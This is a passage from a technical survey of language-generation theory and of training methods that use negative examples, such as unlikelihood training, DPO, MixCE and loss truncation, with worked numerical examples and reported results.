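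A generator with good overall density can also leave gaps, such as a topic it never covers. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the target. When strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed local density can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection. In two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text, there may be no generator that is best for every target, because improving local coverage for one can reduce it for another.

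### Allowing some errors

Even a density of 1/2 may take far too long to reach. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so the generator gets credit for the $i$-th string of the target only if it produces that string by step $D(i)$. For some countable collections, every generator that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero when only on-time strings count, whatever the deadlines. The adversary imitates a sparse language for so long that a generator that avoids risking errors misses the deadlines.

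If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that tends to zero, it can reach a timely density of 1/2 for any deadline that grows faster than linearly. Such an error rate is not enough to reach this density with linear deadlines. Suppose $D(i)=i^2$, so the 1,000th string is due by step one million. The error rate must then fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$, which is 0.1% at that step.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study error rates that need not vanish. Let $W_t$ be the set of steps up to $t$ at which the output is not a new valid string. An algorithm $\beta$-generates if

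$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{|W_t|}{t}\le\beta$$

An algorithm that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but the share of steps with errors approaches zero, so its error rate is $\beta=0$. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every $\beta$ above zero, some collection allows generation at error rate $\beta$ but no lower. They also construct a collection for which the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

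This hierarchy has little bearing on language models because it involves only uncountable collections. A collection is countable if a computer program defines each of its languages, and finitely many errors are enough for countable collections. The deadline result is more relevant because it applies even to countable collections.

### Staying close to the source

All these results judge individual strings without asking how much probability the source gives them. A different approach requires the whole distribution $q$ of the model to be close to the true source $p$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs:

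$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\max_A|p(A)-q(A)|$$

If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the source produces only valid outputs, the model's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. This follows from taking $A$ to be the set of invalid outputs, for which $p(A)=0$. The bound also limits the loss of coverage, because the model cannot omit any kind of output that makes up more than $\varepsilon$ of the source. Among the models of ten-brace strings, the one with a 10% error rate is at distance 0.10. The one that only repeats its ten training strings makes no errors but is at distance 0.76, because it misses 32 of the 42 valid strings.

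Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, ask when an algorithm can get this close from a finite sample. In their setting, strings have a fixed length and the source produces all valid strings with equal probability. The algorithm must come within $\varepsilon$ of the source with probability at least $1-\delta$. With no limit on computing time, the number of examples it needs grows with the VC dimension of the collection, which is the size of the largest set of strings that the candidates can divide into valid and invalid in every possible way. Given enough examples, all of them valid, the algorithm can achieve both validity and breadth to within $\varepsilon$.

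### Why truthful data are not enough

The guarantee above requires knowing in advance that the target belongs to a suitable collection. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows what can happen without that knowledge. In its example, a learner must choose between two models, one that picks numbers evenly from 0 to 0.5 and another that picks evenly from 0.5 to 1.

The valid outputs include all of one half of the output space and finitely many points scattered through the other. The truthful source draws from the full half or the scattered points with equal probability. If the number of scattered points is much larger than the square of the sample size, the sample will probably contain no repeats, and the two halves will look alike. A model that covers the half with the scattered points has zero probability of producing one of them, so all its outputs are invalid, while a model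 that covers the full half produces only valid outputs. Wu and colleagues prove that for any learner and any sample size, some case of this kind makes the learner choose the wrong model with probability above one third.

The result depends on the learner having to choose from a fixed set of models. An unrestricted learner could avoid all errors by repeating the training data. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the set of facts comes from a known class with finite VC dimension, an unrestricted learner can keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$ and still be as informative as the source, for example by giving as much probability to outputs outside the training data. It considers every set of facts that fits the data and chooses the most informative model that would have a low error rate under every one of them. This method needs no negative examples, but it isn't computationally efficient.

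How much such an assumption helps depends on what we already know about which outputs are valid. If we know the rule for matching braces, there is only one candidate set and nothing left to learn about validity. If we know only that everyone has exactly one birthday, the VC dimension equals the number of people, and the number of examples needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to it.

### From the game to trained models

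The theorem in *On the Limits of Language Generation* rules out exact breadth even when examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. It is still a worst-case result in the choice of target language, because it shows that each algorithm fails on some language in the collection, but not that English is such a language. The game also assumes perfect data. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, when the data contain errors and omissions, generation remains possible for every countable collection only if the contaminated share tends to zero. Contamination more easily breaks the guarantee of positive density, but that guarantee can be recovered if the contaminated share tends to zero and simpler examples come before harder ones. Web text isn't guaranteed to become cleaner as the corpus grows.

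The premise of infinite time matters more. Winning takes a finite number of steps, but the theorem doesn't limit that number, so it doesn't show that any real corpus is large enough. The impossibility results don't establish anything about a particular corpus either. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible texts and candidate languages, and a learner can identify any finite collection in the limit. Strictly speaking, the theorem then no longer applies. The difficulty becomes how large a sample the learner needs, which the singleton rate and the VC dimension address.

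Ignoring probabilities also makes the formal definitions a poor fit for ordinary language models. Softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, so such a model always has breadth and is never consistent, however good it is. The definitions are more informative for samplers that cut off unlikely tokens, since these can produce only some strings. Even then, the theorem doesn't distinguish a sampler that produces one invalid string in a billion from one that produces one in two. Bounds based on total variation or calibration are more useful for predicting error rates.

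The positive results are weaker than they appear because they assume unlimited computation. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that algorithms that can only check whether strings belong to candidate languages cannot always guarantee success after a number of examples that depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. *PAC Learning to Sample* adds that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample from certain collections. The impossibility of exact breadth holds however much computation the generator uses.

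Correct examples alone cannot show that a model's guess about what is valid is too broad, and making the model larger does not change this. Developers have to supply information about errors or rely on assumptions about what is valid, including those built into the network and its training. The theory does not imply that trained models must collapse to a narrow range of outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with GPT models trained on artificial grammars as a sign that models can achieve both validity and breadth, though neither perfectly.

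## Training on examples marked invalid

Hanneke and colleagues worked out how much a learner gains from checking outputs with an invalidity oracle, which is anything that labels an output as valid or invalid on request. The oracle could be a compiler for LaTeX formulas or a panel of human raters for sentences.

### The rectangle example

Their simplest example is a model that can only pick points evenly from a rectangle, while the valid region has some other shape. Suppose the valid region is an L on a 10-by-10 grid, made up of the bottom five rows (50 cells) and the three leftmost cells of each row above (15 cells). The true source picks each of these 65 cells equally often. With the loss capped at 10, two rectangles compare as follows:

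| Model | Validity | True outputs it can produce | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 65% | 100% | 4.61 |
| The bottom five rows | 100% | 77% | 5.32 |

Ordinary likelihood training chooses the whole grid, because any smaller rectangle gives zero probability to some of the real data. A third of the model's output is then invalid, and more data won't reduce that share. The bottom five rows are the best rectangle that avoids invalid output.

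In general, the learner has a class $Q$ of models and a valid set $V$ that contains everything the true source produces. Let OPT be the lowest loss of any model in $Q$ that never produces an invalid output. The learner must find a model $\hat q$ that nearly matches this loss and almost never produces anything the oracle rejects:

$$\text{Loss}(p,\hat q)\le \text{OPT}+\varepsilon_1,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\hat q}(x\notin V)\le\varepsilon_2$$

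This can take a very large number of queries if $\hat q$ must itself belong to $Q$. Suppose each model in the class outputs 0 half the time and a fixed number between 1 and a million the other half, with a different number for each model. The true source always outputs 0, and the oracle accepts only 0 and one hidden number. Only one model in the class is fully valid, and each query rules out at most one of the others, so finding it takes about half a million queries on average.

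Hanneke and colleagues prove a similar result for a less artificial class. Each output is a list of $d$ yes-or-no features, and a model sets some of them on or off at random and leaves the rest off. Each real example has one feature on. Any combination of features from a hidden group of $d/3$ is valid, but any other combination of $d/6$ or more features is invalid. The real examples don't show which features belong to the group. Each query rules out at most one group from a list of candidates that grows exponentially with $d$, so the number of queries needed does too.

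### Leaving the model class

Their algorithm avoids this cost by allowing a final model outside the class:

1. Draw a set of real examples and start an empty list of invalid ones.
2. Find the model in $Q$ with the lowest loss on the real examples, among those that give zero probability to everything on the invalid list.
3. Draw outputs from this model and submit them to the oracle. If all are valid, return the model.
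4. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 2.
5. If no model has passed after $R$ rounds, pick one of the rounds at random. Draw outputs from that round's model, but keep an output only if the model from some later round could also produce it. Replace every other output with a known valid one.

In the hidden-number example, the successive models have only the output 0 in common. Step 5 therefore discards everything else and returns a model that always outputs 0. This model isn't in the class, but its output is always valid and it has the lowest possible loss.

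The filter removes invalid outputs because of how the list grows. If the model from round $i$ often produced invalid outputs that another model could also produce, the oracle would very probably have caught one. Its presence on the list would then exclude the other model from all later rounds. Each later model therefore shares less than $\varepsilon_2/R$ of invalid probability with the model from round $i$, and together they share less than $\varepsilon_2$.

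The filter also reduces coverage only slightly. It discards a valid output only if the chosen round is the last one whose model could produce that output. Each output has at most one such round, so a random choice selects that round with probability at most $1/R$.

The number of queries grows in proportion to $\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2\varepsilon_2}\log|Q|$, where $M$ is the cap on the loss. Doubling the number of candidate models, $|Q|$, adds only a fixed number of queries, while halving the permitted rate of invalid output, $\varepsilon_2$, doubles the number of queries.

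Step 2 doesn't suit neural networks well, because softmax never gives an output zero probability and gradient descent doesn't guarantee the lowest loss under a hard constraint. In practice, developers replace the ban with a penalty.

### Unlikelihood training

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) introduces such a penalty for repetition. Language models that always choose the most probable next word, a method called greedy decoding, tend to get stuck in loops. One model in the paper continued a story about a failing aircraft by repeating "We're going to crash".

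At each position, let $x_t$ be the true next token and $C$ a set of negative candidates, the tokens whose probability should fall. The token-level loss is

$$L_t=-\log q(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-q(c)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is zero if the model assigns the candidates no probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any candidate approaches one. The candidates are all the earlier tokens in the passage except the true next token, so nobody has to label them.

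Suppose the passage is "The roads were covered in ice and", the true next word is "snow", and the vocabulary consists of "snow", "ice" and "fire". "Ice" is then the only negative candidate. The model gives the three words probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Gradient descent on the penalty lowers the candidate's score in proportion to $q(c)$ and raises the score of every other word $v$ in proportion to $\frac{q(c)}{1-q(c)}\,q(v)$. With $\alpha=1$ and a step of size 1 taken directly on the scores, the penalty changes the three scores by +0.45, −0.60 and +0.15, and the likelihood term changes them by +0.70, −0.60 and −0.10.

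| After one step on | snow | ice | fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Likelihood only | 59.0% | 32.2% | 8.8% |
| Penalty only | 51.4% | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 14.7% | 8.5% |

The penalty alone makes "fire" more probable, although the word makes no sense in the sentence. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object to unlikelihood training partly for this reason. They also show that penalizing several candidates may not lower all their scores. If two candidates have probabilities of 70% and 5%, the penalty on the first raises the second's score by 0.117, while the penalty on the second lowers that score by only 0.05.

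The token-level loss covers only positions in real text, but loops occur in text that the model generates. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level loss. The model takes 50 tokens of real text as a prompt and greedily generates 100 more. Each generated token that belongs to a repeated run of words becomes a negative candidate at its own position, with the same penalty $-\log(1-q(c))$. They fine-tuned for 1,500 updates, about half of them on this loss and the rest on the original training loss.

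They tested the models on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word runs, greedy decoding | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level penalty removed most of the repetition without increasing perplexity. Crowd workers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons.

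Jiang and colleagues proposed a loss that compares the true token only with the candidates and leaves other scores alone. On GPT-2, it reduced repeated four-word runs from 50.9% to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for unlikelihood training with both penalties. Perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 on long passages, but it rose from 26 to 64 on passages of 50 tokens, a loss of fit that measuring repetition alone would miss.

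### Pairs of good and bad outputs

Preference losses train on a good and a bad output for the same prompt. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $y^+$ be the preferred output, $y^-$ the other one, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the loss for one pair as

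$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y^+)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y^-)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss depends only on how much the good output's probability has changed relative to the bad one's. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of 20%, and $\beta=0.1$. If training leaves the good output at 20% and reduces the bad one to 2%, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. It also falls to 0.585 if the good output drops to 10% and the bad one to 1%. In the second case, 29 percentage points of probability have moved to outputs outside the training pair.

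Several groups had observed that the probabilities of both the good and the bad output often fall during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the good output's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it by training the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

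Their explanation is geometric. The network summarises the prompt as a vector and scores each word by the inner product of this vector with the word's own. Training on the pair moves the prompt vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the word vectors are $(-1,1)$ for "No", $(-2,0)$ for "Never" and $(1,1)$ for "Yes". The difference is $(1,1)$, and adding it to the prompt vector changes the three scores by 0, −2 and +2. Starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 43.5%, 2.9% and 53.6%. "No" is now much further ahead of "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become the most probable answer. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share mostly cancels in the subtraction, so the remaining direction can favour the opposite answer.

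The same thing happened in safety training when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both outputs in the pair were refusals, so the model was learning to avoid one refusal in favour of a very similar one.

A common remedy is to add an ordinary likelihood term for the good output:

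$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log q(y^+)$$

In the numerical example, the likelihood term adds $0.69\lambda$ to the loss when the good output's probability drops to 10%. Razin and colleagues found that this term prevented the fall in refusals. Refusals rose further when they kept the original loss but trained only on the 5% of pairs whose two outputs were least similar, as scored from the model's internal vectors. DPO also worked when the pairs came from a separate set with human labels. Even with the likelihood term, a pair with two similar outputs remains a poor training example.

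### Where the removed probability goes

Where the removed probability goes also depends on how probable the bad output was initially. DPO lowers $\log q(y^-)$. For a one-token output $c$, this lowers the score of $c$ in proportion to $1-q(c)$, which is close to its maximum of 1 when $c$ is already unlikely. It raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most.

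Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 80% of the time, "Canberra" 19% and "Vienna" 1%. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the scores:

| Update | Sydney | Canberra (correct) | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Lower $\log q(\text{Vienna})$ | 88.4% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| Lower $\log q(\text{Sydney})$ | 73.2% | 25.7% | 1.1% |
| Unlikelihood penalty on Vienna | 80.1% | 18.9% | 1.0% |

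Pushing down "Vienna" lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but lowers that of the correct answer, "Canberra", by almost eight, and nearly all of that probability goes to "Sydney". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The unlikelihood penalty largely avoids it because the penalty's strength is proportional to the candidate's own probability. Pushing down "Sydney" raises the probability of "Canberra" because "Canberra" is the most probable alternative.

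Squeezing is therefore most likely when the negative examples come from people or other models, since the model being trained may give them very little probability. It usually gives its own outputs more. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also attributes squeezing to negative examples that are too easy. DPO makes smaller updates on pairs that the model already separates well, but these updates are often still too large. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from single tokens to whole answers in reinforcement learning.

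Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens when all the negatives are the model's own mistakes. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times per round. One version learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the share of test problems each solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256:

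| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with the standard algorithm PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Training only on correct solutions made the model repeat the approaches it already favoured, and it lost the ability to solve some problems that it could previously solve with enough attempts. Training only on mistakes gave about the same accuracy without this loss, but it did not help the model solve more problems within 256 attempts on this test. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the model trained on its mistakes solved 53.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, up from 46.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative examples refine what the model already knows. As with "Canberra", this works if the correct answer is already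 among the likely alternatives.

### Whether avoidance generalises

Marking an output as invalid helps little if the model learns to avoid only that output. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied this with school science questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the option with the highest ratio of the first copy's probability to the second's. On test questions that neither copy had seen, Mistral-7B scored 60% before fine-tuning, 66% after training on correct answers, and 81% when both copies were used.

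Most of the gain came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Since so few wrong answers can't teach much science, Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge and the negative examples made it usable. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even unrelated text from another test raised accuracy to about 70%. Training a copy of the model on only correct answers barely lowered the likelihood it assigned to plausible errors.

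These results concern choosing between given options, and the method can't easily generate text. The second copy may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which wouldn't help a chatbot avoid falsehoods of its own.

Negative examples can teach a model a rule or bring out knowledge it already has, but they can't supply a missing fact. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no rule that the model could generalise, so ruling out one wrong date raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1/365 to 1/364.

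A label on a whole answer also doesn't show where the error is. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a model to imitate 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved substantially, though it stayed 5–10% behind one that imitated correct solutions. Many steps in a wrong solution are evidently worth learning, and penalizing the whole solution makes those steps less likely too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) points out that existing methods give a formatting slip the same weight as a deep flaw in the reasoning. It trains a model to write coherent solutions with wrong answers, to use as more informative negative examples.

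### Penalising risky factual tokens

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, apply the penalty only to words that state facts. They start from ordinary fine-tuning data, in which the target answers may themselves contain unsupported claims. Each sentence has a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, which it can also inherit from earlier sentences it relies on. For a factual token $y$ in a risky sentence, they add the term

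$$-\lambda\, r\log\bigl(1-q(y)\bigr)$$

This penalty has the same form as the unlikelihood penalty, but it applies to the same token whose probability the cross-entropy term raises. If we ignore that PRISM averages the two terms over different numbers of tokens, their sum is lowest at $q(y)=1/(1+\lambda r)$, which is 95% for $\lambda=0.1$ and $r=0.5$. This penalty therefore limits the model's confidence in a doubtful claim but doesn't teach it to say something else.

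The penalty also applies only if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by $1-r$ and the other tokens share the difference. Suppose the token has a probability of 80% and its nearest rival 15%. At a risk of 0.1, the probabilities would become 72% and 21%, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.5, they would become 40% and 45%, so it doesn't. A token with the maximum risk of 1 never receives the penalty.

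Xu and colleagues found that replacing ordinary fine-tuning with PRISM raised the average score on factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1-8B. Average scores on general tests also rose at least slightly, although Llama's score on the broad knowledge test MMLU fell from 50.7 to 47.7. For Qwen3-4B, PRISM's factual average was above that of ordinary fine-tuning at $\lambda=0.1$ but below it at 0.01 and 0.5, and a gain of half a point is hard to distinguish from this variation. The two question-answering tests supplied retrieved documents, so they don't show whether the model makes fewer errors when answering from memory.

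### Text seen only as a negative example

A model may have to store information about a specific text to avoid it. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether this information can resurface. He used DPO to train the small model Pythia-160M to prefer random passwords to 2,560 specific ones after the word "regular". He then trained it to produce 95% of those specific passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5% appeared in training only as rejected examples.

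After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of these held-out passwords about 13% more probability than chance. Each password has 16 tokens from a set of 26, so the model was about seven times as likely as random guessing to produce a complete password, but the probability was only about one in $6\times10^{21}$.

The effect appeared in all eight runs, but only under narrow conditions. Roger measured it at the point in training where it was strongest. It required the two prefixes and freezing half of the network during the DPO stage. It also disappeared in some models and when the held-out passwords made up too large a share. The experiment gives developers a reason to keep real passwords and unpatched security flaws out of negative examples, but it isn't evidence that ordinary negative examples make a model produce the errors they contain.

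## Mixing a loss for coverage with a loss for validity

Negative examples show a model where not to put probability, but someone has to find and label them. In principle, a different loss could do the same job without labels. Cross-entropy training minimizes $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which researchers call the forward KL. Exchanging the two distributions gives the reverse KL:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

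The forward KL penalizes a model for missing outputs that the source produces, because it averages over real data. The reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes those that the source doesn't produce.

### The two directions on small examples

Suppose the source produces A and B equally often and never produces C. One model gives C a probability of 5%, and another never produces B. The table gives both divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The infinite values come from dividing by zero, and the figures in brackets replace a probability of zero with $10^{-30}$.

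| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks onto C | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0.05 | infinite (3.3) |
| Drops B | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite (33.8) | 0.69 |

Under the forward KL, the penalty for a leak of size $\varepsilon$ is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, or roughly $\varepsilon$, no matter how absurd C is. Under the reverse KL, the penalty depends mostly on the floor. With a floor of $10^{-10}$, the penalty for the same leak is 0.95 instead of 3.3. A developer choosing between these two models would pick the one that leaks if they used forward KL and the one that drops B if they used reverse KL.

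Both divergences are zero when $q=p$. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two divergences also give nearly the same updates when a model is close to its target. The direction therefore matters only when the model starts far from the target or cannot reach it.

A model might fail to reach its target because it can't tell several questions apart and has to answer them all from one distribution. If the questions are equally common, the forward KL is lowest at the ordinary average of the true distributions. The reverse KL is lowest at their geometric average, rescaled to sum to one. This average is small wherever any of the true distributions is close to zero.

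Take birthdays again, spread evenly over the year. Suppose that for each person the source gives the right date 95% of the time, "I don't know" 5% of the time, and each wrong date one time in a million. A model that can't tell the people apart would end up as follows:

| Loss | "I don't know" | A wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 5% | 94.7% |
| Reverse KL | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Minimizing the reverse KL makes a rare answer the default because only that answer is valid in every case. This doesn't help when a trigram model's options are "her mind" and "his mind", since neither is valid in every case.

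Zucchet and Linderman also work out how far the forward KL spreads a model out. They measure spread by entropy, the average of minus the log probability that a distribution gives to its own outputs. At a minimum of the cross-entropy, multiplying all the model's scores by a common factor can't lower the loss any further. This requires the average score to be the same under $p$ and $q$, and it follows that

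$$H(q)=H(p,q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

on average over contexts. The model's entropy therefore exceeds the source's by exactly the divergence that training failed to remove. In the trigram example, the source has zero entropy in each context, while the model's entropy and its loss are both 0.69.

The identity held closely in OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on the data each model was last trained on. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to leak probability outside the data distribution rather than be overconfident about likely tokens. However, entropy alone doesn't show where the extra probability goes, and some of it may fall on rare but valid words.

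### How MixCE combines them

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, train language models on a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one in each direction:

$$L=-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]-(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]$$

When the mixing weight $\eta$ is 1, the combined loss is the ordinary training loss. The second term measures how probable a text sampled from the model is under the true source. Zhang and colleagues compare this to human evaluation, in which people judge the quality of a model's outputs.

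Unlike the reverse KL, the reverse cross-entropy has no term rewarding the model for high entropy. On its own, it is lowest when the model always produces the single most probable text. The forward term, which Zhang and colleagues expect to prevent this, does so only partly. In the example where real writers choose "ice" nine times in ten and "snow" once in ten, the loss with $\eta=0.5$ is lowest when the model assigns "snow" a probability of 3.2%, whereas a mixture of the two KL divergences would be lowest at exactly 10%.

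The larger obstacle is that the second term needs $p(x)$ for texts that the model has made up. A corpus contains samples from $p$ but not its probabilities, and a sentence missing from the corpus may be impossible or just unseen. Zhang and colleagues get round this with four changes to the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]$, the quantity to increase:

1. Replace $\log p(x)$ with $p(x)$.
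2. Write the average as a sum. Since $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\log q$, the gradient is $\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)\,\nabla\log q(x)$.
3. Read the same sum as an average over real data, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[q(x)\,\nabla\log q(x)]$. Nobody now has to compute $p(x)$, because sampling from the corpus takes care of it.
4. Replace $q(x)$, the probability of the whole text, with the probability of each token in turn. A text of 400 tokens with a probability of 10% each has a probability of $10^{-400}$, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

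Write $q_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the real token at position $t$. Adding the forward term back gives the final update direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\sum_t\bigl(\eta+(1-\eta)\,q_t\bigr)\nabla\log q_t$$

This is ordinary training with a weight on each token, and it takes no extra computation. With $\eta=0.1$, a real token has a weight of 0.91 if the model gives it a probability of 90%, and 0.11 if the model gives it 1%.

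The second and third steps are exact, but the first removes most of the penalty for invalid output. In the example with A, B and C, leaking 5% of the model's probability onto C raises the reverse cross-entropy by 3.4 nats with a floor of $10^{-30}$ on $p(x)$. Its replacement, the average of $p(x)$ over the model's outputs, falls only from 0.5 to 0.475. The average is still 0.5 for the model that drops B, so the replacement keeps the preference for narrow models but loses the heavy penalty for leaks.

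The final loss also isn't computed on any text that the model generates. This is clearer in Zhang and colleagues' second derivation, where one approximation replaces the model's own earlier tokens with human ones. Training therefore doesn't cover what the model does after it makes a mistake.

The remaining loss reinforces the real tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This can help because GPT-2, on average, assigns higher probability to human text than to its own samples. Shifting probability towards likely tokens therefore brings its samples closer to human text, up to a point. Shifting it too far leads to the repetitive loops of greedy decoding, and models trained with $\eta=0$ did degenerate.

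### Experiments with MixCE

Zhang and colleagues first tested the loss on data whose true source they knew. They built artificial languages in which each word depends only on the previous one and some pairs of words never occur. They trained small networks on samples from these languages, using six objectives, four of which used the true probabilities. The table shows the results for a language with a 1,000-word vocabulary and probabilities taken from web text. The first column of numbers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of distance from the true source, and the second is the average probability the model gives to a forbidden pair.

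| Objective | Distance from the source | Probability of a forbidden pair (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.081 | 150 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 6 |
| Mixture of the two KLs | 0.075 | 117 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.302 | 19 |
| MixCE with true probabilities | 0.074 | 114 |
| MixCE as used in practice | 0.079 | 142 |

The reverse KL almost eliminated forbidden pairs but gave the worst overall match. Mixing the two losses improved both measures when the true probabilities were used. The practical version kept only about a quarter of that improvement, which is consistent with how much the approximations discard. The practical version was no better than the forward KL on some of the smaller artificial languages.

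The gains looked larger when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (WebText) and stories from an online forum (WritingPrompts). The main measure was Mauve, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text and gives 1 for a perfect match. They sampled from each model in two ways: directly, and with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the total. They tuned this share for each model. The table shows the largest GPT-2 they tested, with 774 million parameters:

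| Data | Ordinary training, direct | MixCE, direct | Ordinary training, top-p | MixCE, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WebText | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| WritingPrompts | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

For the two smaller model sizes, tuned top-p sampling reduced the gap between MixCE and ordinary training to at most 0.02 on all three datasets, and ordinary training did slightly better on WebText. The best value of p was always 0.99 for MixCE, but as low as 0.85 for ordinary training. MixCE training seems to have much of the same effect as well-tuned sampling.

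Part of the improvement also came from Mauve's sensitivity to text length, because the two models' outputs on WikiText differed in length. When Zhang and colleagues compared 100-token fragments, both training methods scored 0.93 on WikiText, which eliminated the gap of 0.20. Small gains remained on the other datasets.

Human readers preferred MixCE's directly sampled text on WikiText, by 135 votes to 85, and on WebText, by 139 to 79. On stories, MixCE received 111 votes to 119. The readers did not compare outputs from top-p sampling. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know whether MixCE makes text more factual. The best value of $\eta$ also varied between datasets, and searching for it would take too much compute in pretraining.

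### What each loss does with a noisy example

Real training data contain errors, and the forward KL makes a model cover those too. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 examples from Gigaword, a headline-writing dataset. In 35% of them, the headline contained a fact missing from the text it summarised. One headline said Microsoft would release an upgrade on "Thursday", though the text gave no day. A model that learns to predict such a word must often invent dates for other articles.

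Loss truncation skips the training examples with the highest loss. The model first trains on all the examples, because early losses are not very informative. After that, training skips any example whose loss is in the top fraction $c$ of recent losses. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others, and made up over 80% of the examples with a loss above 40. Human raters judged the resulting summaries more factually accurate than those of the baselines, and about as accurate as the reference headlines.

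Skipping examples keeps the loss finite without giving up all control over the distance from the source. If $p_c$ is the source after removing a fraction $c$ of its data, Kang and Hashimoto prove that

$$\text{TV}(p,q)^2\le\tfrac12 D(p_c\,\|\,q)+2c+c^2$$

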